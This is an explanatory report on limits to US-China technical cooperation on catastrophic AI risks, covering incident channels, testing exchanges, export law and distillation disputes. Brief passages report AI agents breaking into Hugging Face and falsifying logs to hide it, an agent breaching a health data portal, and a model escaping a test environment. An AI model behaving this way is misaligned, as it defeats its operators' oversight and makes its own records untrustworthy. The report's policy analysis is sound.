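# Limits on US-China technical cooperation on catastrophic AI risks

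## What would technical cooperation on AI risks involve?

Technical cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) risks means safety research, testing or engineering that the United States and China carry out jointly or coordinate with each other. It does not include talks about policy alone. The two countries build the world's most capable AI systems, and officials in both say they worry about some of the same disasters. Their governments do almost no technical work together, though their scientists do more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

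### Risks that cross borders

Much of what can go wrong with AI is a domestic matter. Castro (2025) writes in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* that if a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage is local, and each country can deal with it through its own regulators and liability rules. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere, whichever country it came from. Catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass harm, mostly crosses borders in this way. It comes mainly from frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

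Two of the four recurring dangers are biological and cyber misuse. In biological misuse, a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, which would then spread across borders. In cyber misuse, a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software that hospitals, banks and power grids abroad also run. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that the computer systems his country most depends on could be in serious danger from two American models, GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI and Mythos from Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

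Military accidents are a different kind of danger because they can happen without anyone intending harm. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) lists geopolitical crises that begin when an autonomous military system fails. The other side may have minutes to decide whether it is seeing a malfunction or an attack.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Small cases have already occurred. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In August 2026, a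 Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, got out of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. None of these incidents came near mass harm, but they make the cross-border part of the argument much less hypothetical than it was a year or two ago.

Chinese regulators have formally recognized loss of control as a risk since September 2024, when a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledged that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which quotes Tse, reports that Chinese policymakers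 generally treat AI as powerful but governable.

### Who would take part

Several US offices are involved. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI strategy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official name for AI (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The Commerce Department has two jobs that conflict in this area. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, including those on exports to China, while a small centre in the department runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including its dangerous abilities.

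That centre has had three names. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. A spy agency's involvement makes it harder to imagine American testers comparing notes with Chinese ones.

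American companies hold the models, so the two countries can exchange little beyond general principles without the companies' involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let the Commerce Department's centre examine models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

China has no single body that matches the American centre. The closest in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it is a network of existing institutions whose main work is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself. ZDNet Korea's *중 AI 안전 연구소 출범 8개월…"실질 감독 없이 외교만 앞세워"* reported that eight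 months after the launch it still had neither dedicated staff nor its own budget.

Its member institutions do the testing. They include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, and two government-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Tsinghua University is the hub. An American official would therefore need several counterparts. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends CAICT for evaluations, the Shanghai laboratory for technical research, and TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for standards. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI hold the models, as their American rivals do, but many of the Chinese companies publish the weights, the learned numbers that make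 up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Universities in both countries work together without waiting for their governments, often for reasons unrelated to geopolitics, such as a colleague's expertise. Experts also meet regularly in unofficial dialogues, or track II talks, where they don't speak for their governments. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes using these talks for the less sensitive subjects and leaving the rest to the official channel.

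### From warnings to joint research

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent on the safe use of AI without undertaking any joint work. In collaboration, parties work together on a shared goal, as the American and British safety institutes did when they ran a joint research and testing exercise. Scholars in other fields use the three terms differently, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, but these definitions suit the US-China case because a government may well accept coordination and refuse collaboration.

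How much a joint effort reveals depends on what the two sides exchange. The possible exchanges fall into a rough order, from least to most revealing.

1. Incident warnings. One government tells the other that an AI system has gone wrong and may affect it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. A warning discloses that something happened and perhaps which system did it.

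2. Risk definitions. The two sides compare what they regard as dangerous, including "red lines", the thresholds of ability or behaviour at which a model calls for greater caution. Such a comparison shows what each side fears and very little about how it builds models. Much of the material is public already. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, for instance, published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025.

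3. Test results. One side reports how a particular model performed, for example whether it gave usable advice on making a dangerous chemical. The reader learns how capable the model is and where its defences are weak. The Shanghai laboratory has published results of this kind, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes.

4. Test methods. These are the questions, software and procedures behind the results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington expects to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in its new dialogue with Beijing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency. Some methods have already travelled: ZDNet Korea reports that the Shanghai laboratory ran its evaluations on Inspect, software from the British institute. The White House,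 on the other hand, had still not published its own testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

5. Safeguards. These are the measures that stop a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, or monitoring what its agents do. A full account of a safeguard is also an account of how the developer trains or runs the model, and possibly a guide to getting round the protection.

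6. Model access. Testers from the other side run the model themselves. An announcement of May 2026 by CAISI, as the American centre then was, shows how much this can involve even among friends. Developers frequently gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, some of the models were unreleased, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings.

7. Joint research. Mixed teams share code, data and unfinished ideas, perhaps for years. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner at this level could plant a hidden weakness in a shared system or misuse computing power lent for the project.

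This order is only approximate. A single result from a test of cyberattack skills may be more sensitive than a jointly written theory paper, and much of the academic work between the two countries is on the top rung even though it reveals only what the researchers chose to publish. Access to models is also unequal. Anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used one of them, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. American testers can examine such models without asking Beijing, but Chinese testers have no equivalent access to the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

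Commentators who favour engagement mostly ask for the lower and middle levels of cooperation. RAND considers it safer to avoid technical matters and to talk about incident reporting, red lines and risk management. Sheehan goes further and thinks that ways of testing for dangerous abilities would be among the most valuable things to share, though he would fall back on broader approaches to testing if the details proved too risky. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) proposes an exchange of technical best practices that would not include access to American models. Writers also differ on what counts as "technical". RAND files incident reporting under non-technical cooperation, while Bucknall and colleagues treat common standards for AI incidents as part of technical safety work.

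### Why safety work can be dual use

Deeper cooperation is delicate because much safety technology is dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful or protective purposes and military or harmful ones. Car brakes, an analogy RAND also uses for AI, let a driver stop in an emergency, but a driver who trusts them can also go faster.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those rated highly. The technique can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to repeat Communist Party ideology, depending on who does the rating. A test that measures how well a model conducts cyberattacks can likewise be used to train a better attacker. Some safety work also makes models more capable in general, which specialists call capability spillover. Even without a leak, an army that finds its AI more dependable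 may use it in riskier places, where its remaining faults could start a crisis.

### Three kinds of limit

Political reluctance, export law and conditions on research funding can each prevent a joint project between Americans and Chinese. They bind different people, and removing one leaves the others in place. People often confuse them because the outcome looks the same from outside.

Political reluctance is a choice by those in office. VOA reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. A president can stop American officials from discussing safeguards with Chinese officials without a statute, and can later allow those discussions without asking Congress. Beijing is also suspicious. In September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called proposals by American AI executives to slow frontier development a "coordinated play" to preserve American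 dominance, according to CNA.

US export law applies regardless of the president's attitude to cooperation, and it covers private companies and universities as well as officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a Commerce Control List of controlled items, including encryption software. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence. If an American laboratory releases controlled technology to a Chinese citizen working in Boston, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. But the rules largely exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers intend to publish freely.

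Conditions on research funding apply only to those who accept the money. The Pentagon, for example, keeps the Section 1286 list of foreign research institutions that it considers a risk to research it funds. An American professor who designs and openly publishes a safety test with a colleague at a listed institution may put a Pentagon grant at risk, even if export rules do not restrict the publication.

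Academics face several of these limits at once. National guidance tends to ask them to consider whether others could misuse their findings, look into a partner's military links, and check names against sanctions lists. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks address the specific technology involved. A researcher can complete them all and still not know whether a given AI safety test would help a rival.

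## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI risks?

The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Both have also affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements commits either side to share a test result, a testing method, a safeguard or a model. American officials have described two further understandings, on testing and on military AI, but the evidence for them is mostly those officials' own statements.

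| Step | What it promised | Who stands behind it | Most revealing exchange it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No commitment | – | Risk definitions |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Both governments | Risk definitions (one red line) |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | Both, in officials' remarks | Unsettled |
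| Washington summit, September 2026 | The dialogue and an incident channel | Both, in writing | Incident warnings, risk definitions |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | An exchange of testing practices | Bessent | Test methods |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent | Risk definitions (one red line) |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. That month, both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a multinational statement on the dangers of frontier models. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly, drifting into politics and trade. The United States had sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political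 and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch and warn that it could happen again.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* makes the meeting's failure look less like a staffing error. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator all took part, though in supporting roles. The National Security Council and the State Department, neither of which is a technical body, led the American side. The two governments seem to have wanted different things. Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If that reading is right, a few more engineers on the Chinese side would not have made the meeting succeed.

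The next step required no technical knowledge. In November 2024, Biden and Xi each endorsed keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government thought the policy was sensible for its own reasons, and neither side's restraint depended on the other's. They negotiated only the time and place of the announcement.

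That makes the statement a clear case of coordination rather than collaboration. It discloses nothing about how either country builds or tests its systems, and outsiders cannot check it. It also covers only the decision itself, not the software that warns a president of an attack, although a mistake there could be just as dangerous.

### A dialogue in principle

Official talks on AI then lapsed until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace their revival to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump met Xi in Beijing five weeks later. Afterwards Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors.

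Beijing confirmed a narrower version. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

Bessent's aim of keeping AI models out of the wrong hands is hard to reconcile with the open release of many Chinese models, which the groups he had in mind can already download. Serious talks about that aim would soon have to address open release. MacCarthy and Schonander advise American negotiators not to press China on it, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. They suggest that the two sides instead work on making open models more secure, a technical problem that nobody has solved.

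American analysts also disagreed about the dialogue's purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo imagined a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals too ambitious. They hoped for frequent contact between technical specialists in government agencies, without trading concessions or discussing export controls. The deal that followed in September came closest to Triolo's idea but included no red lines.

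### The September agreement

Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, a few days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue was now in place and might next meet in two months. Bessent also said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

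The Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a round of trade talks and mentions only in its last sentence that the teams also discussed AI. It names He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The delegations matched this time, since all three are economic officials, but none of them runs a body that tests AI models.

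The summit produced the firmest commitments so far. The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, and China released its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which are almost identical. Each establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and records an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. The American text schedules the next exchange "by" November 2026 where the Chinese text has "in", and it uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

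The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it shows why one side's account of an agreement may be unreliable. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry took care not to accept it. The ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

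The two sides differed more over purpose. The published passages commit them only to exchange views. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A month later he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI worldwide.

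Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports this remark alongside Xi's call at the White House to keep AI's development under human control. Beijing therefore presents the dialogue as a step towards common rules, while Trump resists rules that might slow American companies. An incident channel suits both because it doesn't require either to regulate anything.

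### What the incident channel leaves open

The two governments have published very little detail about warnings, even though a warning reveals less than anything else they could share. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, but the published passages refer only to "incidents" and set no threshold.

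Two events from the summer of 2026 show why a threshold matters. Agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Both the agents and the platform were American, though Chinese companies also publish their models there. The Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of its test environment in Britain. Either event could have been the first sign of something worse, but it is not obvious that either would have prompted a call between Washington and Beijing.

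Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism made specifically for AI crises. It would need designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks these would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early, and would require both countries to admit they are vulnerable but not to trust each other first. The classification scheme would require some technical work, because officials can't rank incidents by seriousness unless they agree on, for example, what it means for an agent to escape its operators' control.

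Experience with other direct lines gives some reason to doubt that an AI channel would work. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, accepts that an AI channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the two governments would use it well. He also notes that it does not include the private sector, which is a serious gap because a company will often know about an incident before its government does.

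The summit produced a separate promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned during a confrontation, officers might need those communications more than the AI channel. Neither published passage on AI explains how the two would work together.

### The promise to compare tests

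Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November went further than anything the two governments had put in writing. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that Washington expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

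This was an American official's forecast, and the September texts contain no such commitment. "Best practices" could also cover very different things, from a presentation on how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, to the actual questions testers use to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Both count as test methods, but only sharing the questions would reveal much.

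The two countries are more likely to start with the general version. So little American testing work has been published that US officials would have to either show Beijing material the American public hasn't seen or discuss only principles. Starting would be easier for China because the Shanghai AI Laboratory already publishes some of its work.

Bessent has also named possible subjects for the dialogue, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These subjects cover much of what both countries say they fear, and they are also the ones on which detailed test methods would be most sensitive.

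### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The Chinese readout contains a related but broader statement about AI in general. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). This was Xi's own proposal, whereas the readout uses the word "agreed" for a plan to develop the overall relationship between the two countries.

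Bessent's description was itself inconsistent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding from one interview:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

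A drone that chose its own target would break the rule in the first version but could comply with the last, provided that a person had ordered the operation. The same is true of most of what armed forces want from autonomous weapons, so it matters a great deal which version the leaders had in mind, if any. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

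Human involvement may not mean much in practice either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He said China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon is moving in a similar direction. Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

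It is quite plausible that the two leaders agreed on the general principle of human control, as Bessent says. Both governments endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024, and Xi spoke of human control again in Shenzhen. Bessent also described the planned dialogue in May before Beijing did, and Beijing confirmed the core of his description within days. But the episode over "super intelligence" shows how readily American officials can present Xi's politeness as consent, and a military promise means little until both sides have accepted the same wording.

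Trump's own remarks were even less specific. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd, but he did not say what the guardrails were. On the same trip, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports.

### Has the dialogue met?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that specialists from the two countries had held a working session under the new dialogue, and neither government appears to have named a delegation. The promised November exchange may have been only the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the phrase referred to that meeting. If so, the exchange took up part of a single hour in which the leaders also discussed trade and Taiwan.

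Trade officials moved faster. The Board of Trade, which came out of the same series of summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry said that an agricultural working group would follow. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group as saying that farm trade is easier to advance than AI. Experts in unofficial dialogues can proceed without waiting for the governments, but they can't make commitments on their behalf.

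The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some form, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026). AI will have to compete with trade for time there, because the two countries have not finished negotiating their tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

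## Why do US policymakers resist sharing AI safety work with China?

American officials who resist sharing AI safety work with China worry mostly about losing the US lead, helping a government they distrust, and making Chinese military AI easier to use. The AI dialogue has moved more slowly than trade talks partly because of these worries and partly because the summit agenda is crowded. A week before Xi's September visit, Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China on AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

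In Congress, the disagreement cuts across party lines. When the plan for a dialogue emerged in May 2026, Semafor's *Debatable* quoted Republican senator James Lankford in favour of it and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal against it. Blumenthal was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

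### Relative advantage

Sharing AI safety work can help both countries but still shrink the American lead over China. If a joint method saves American developers one month of work and Chinese developers three, the lead shrinks by two months. Bucknall and colleagues count this among the main reasons a leading state may refuse to cooperate. They add that the rival can gain from the finished research or from the knowledge and resources it receives during the collaboration.

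The dispute is about how much a delay of a few months would matter. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers know, so secrecy may only delay them. But it argues that even a short delay could matter if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Such a speedup looks more plausible now than when RAND published its commentary in January 2025. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are beginning to use their most sophisticated models to train the next generation. Some researchers believe that the first company to master this could get too far ahead for others to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

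Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, reply that the United States will have to live with powerful Chinese AI whatever it does. China has enough skilled engineers and lacks mainly computing power, which Washington can't withhold forever. A tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold increase in performance, so the country with more of it can't count on staying far ahead. If they are right, the United States has a lasting interest in how safe Chinese systems are. Their argument is weaker if models that improve their successors turn a small lead into a large one. Even then, the leader would suffer from a disaster that its rival caused while trying to catch up.

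The objection about relative advantage is strongest when a safety method also makes models more capable, and weak when the two sides exchange only a warning or a definition.

### Distillation and distrust

American distrust of China is much older than the AI race, but in 2026 it centred on distillation. This means training one model on another's outputs, which can copy part of the other model's ability. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese actors of distillation on an industrial scale. He said it let them release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

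On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a more detailed accusation against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that since 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, from exchanges with American models.

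The agencies alleged that the companies sent requests through many different routes to get around access rules, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the agencies said distillation strengthened China's military and cyberattack capabilities and had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies did not claim in that phrase that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

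China denied the accusation the next day. Its commerce ministry called the claims groundless, accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that the accused Chinese companies broke their American suppliers' rules by evading them. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance and, in the same reply, called for more cooperation with the United States.

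If the agencies are right, Chinese companies will take what they can use, so American officials have good reason to withhold detailed safeguards or the questions in a sensitive test. They have much less reason to withhold a warning about a runaway AI agent. The alleged campaigns ran through ordinary commercial services, so cancelling talks between the two governments would not stop them.

Distillation may strengthen the case for sharing some safeguards. Kratsios warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails. He meant the ones that keep answers politically neutral, but a copied model that lost its protections against biological misuse would endanger both countries.

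The Trump administration evidently did not consider the accusation a reason to stop talks with China. On the day the agencies published it, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Twelve days later, Bessent met He Lifeng and announced that the AI dialogue was in place.

### Would Beijing reciprocate?

Some senior US officials doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an AI agreement with China, the Los Angeles Times reports. An outside government can't easily tell whether a Chinese laboratory has run the tests it promised or reported the bad results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises an economic model by Fudenberg and Koh that shows a similar difficulty. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them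 to sustain a slower pace.

Recent events have added to US reluctance. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese technology companies refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip to China. The advisers had arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, so bad timing may partly explain the refusal. Observers still saw it as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy.

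Chinese officials could make the same complaint about the United States. Anthropic's Project Glasswing helps about 150 organisations in 15 countries protect their systems against the kinds of attack its Mythos model made possible. No Chinese institution takes part, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, as MacCarthy and Schonander report. Anthropic had obvious security reasons to refuse, but to Beijing it must look as though Americans want openness mainly from China.

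Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes avoiding this problem through what he calls "parallel" discussions and actions. Each country would explain how it identifies, tests for and reduces a particular risk, and each would then act, for its own reasons, on what it learned. Neither would adopt a safeguard in return for a concession, so the United States would have no Chinese promise to verify. If Chinese officials shared little, the United States would have given away only the information it chose to disclose.

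A parallel arrangement works well when the US loses little by disclosing its work. Disclosing a valuable testing method could be a serious loss, and the arrangement doesn't guarantee that China would share anything in return.

The Americans might also learn more than they expect. RAND notes that all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, while the United States was still discussing such requirements. Chinese officials could explain which of their rules had produced useful reports without revealing how anyone builds a model.

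### Exposing weaknesses and slowing American firms

Cooperation can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite tests of a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, which draw on sensitive national security information. To write a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon, experts must decide which steps are hard and which answers are correct. A hostile reader could learn from those decisions even without access to the model. Negotiators can reduce this danger by excluding such tests, but that would also exclude some of the risks that worry both countries most.

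In September, Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that regulation would help China gain on the United States. Officials who share this view worry that a safety dialogue could become a way to restrain American companies, which have more to lose from shared limits on the pace of development because they are ahead.

Some supporters of talks with China do want to restrain AI development. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September to seek common rules with China for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause in developing them, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). An official who opposes a pause therefore has some reason to wonder whether talks would lead to one.

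MacCarthy and Schonander try to remove this fear by keeping limits on AI development off the agenda. They want the talks to exclude bargaining, binding treaties and even shared norms. American and Chinese officials would tell each other how their countries' laboratories test models, without agreeing to slow anything down. Public pressure for a pause might still grow, but it has already grown in the United States without a working dialogue with China.

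### Seatbelts and brakes

RAND's 2025 commentary warns that sharing AI safety technology, which it likens to "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". This objection would hold even if nothing leaked and China kept every promise.

US policymakers worry that helping China make its AI systems more reliable could lead its military to use them more. A commander who expects a targeting program to make mistakes will keep it away from important missions. If American researchers help make it more reliable, he may use it sooner, more often and in places where a mistake would do more damage. US officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons.

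RAND sees two dangers for the United States besides the risk that such a mistake starts a crisis. China could become a more formidable competitor, and wider civilian adoption of AI could lead to accidents that spread beyond China's borders.

The expected number of failures is the number of deployments multiplied by the chance that each one fails, so better safety can lead to more accidents if it increases deployments enough.

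| Situation | Deployments | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| After sharing, same use | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| After sharing, double the use | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| After sharing, triple the use | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |

Sharing halves the failure rate, but once use has tripled, the expected number of failures is 50% higher than before. The two effects cancel out at 20 deployments. In general, sharing reduces expected failures only if use grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls.

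Failures in military roles may also do more harm. If the army moved to 15 deployments at a 1% failure rate, it could expect 0.15 failures instead of 0.2. But if each failure in the new roles did twice as much damage, the expected harm would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 in units of the original damage. Sharing therefore lowers the total risk only if it reduces the failure rate by a larger factor than the growth in use times the growth in harm per failure.

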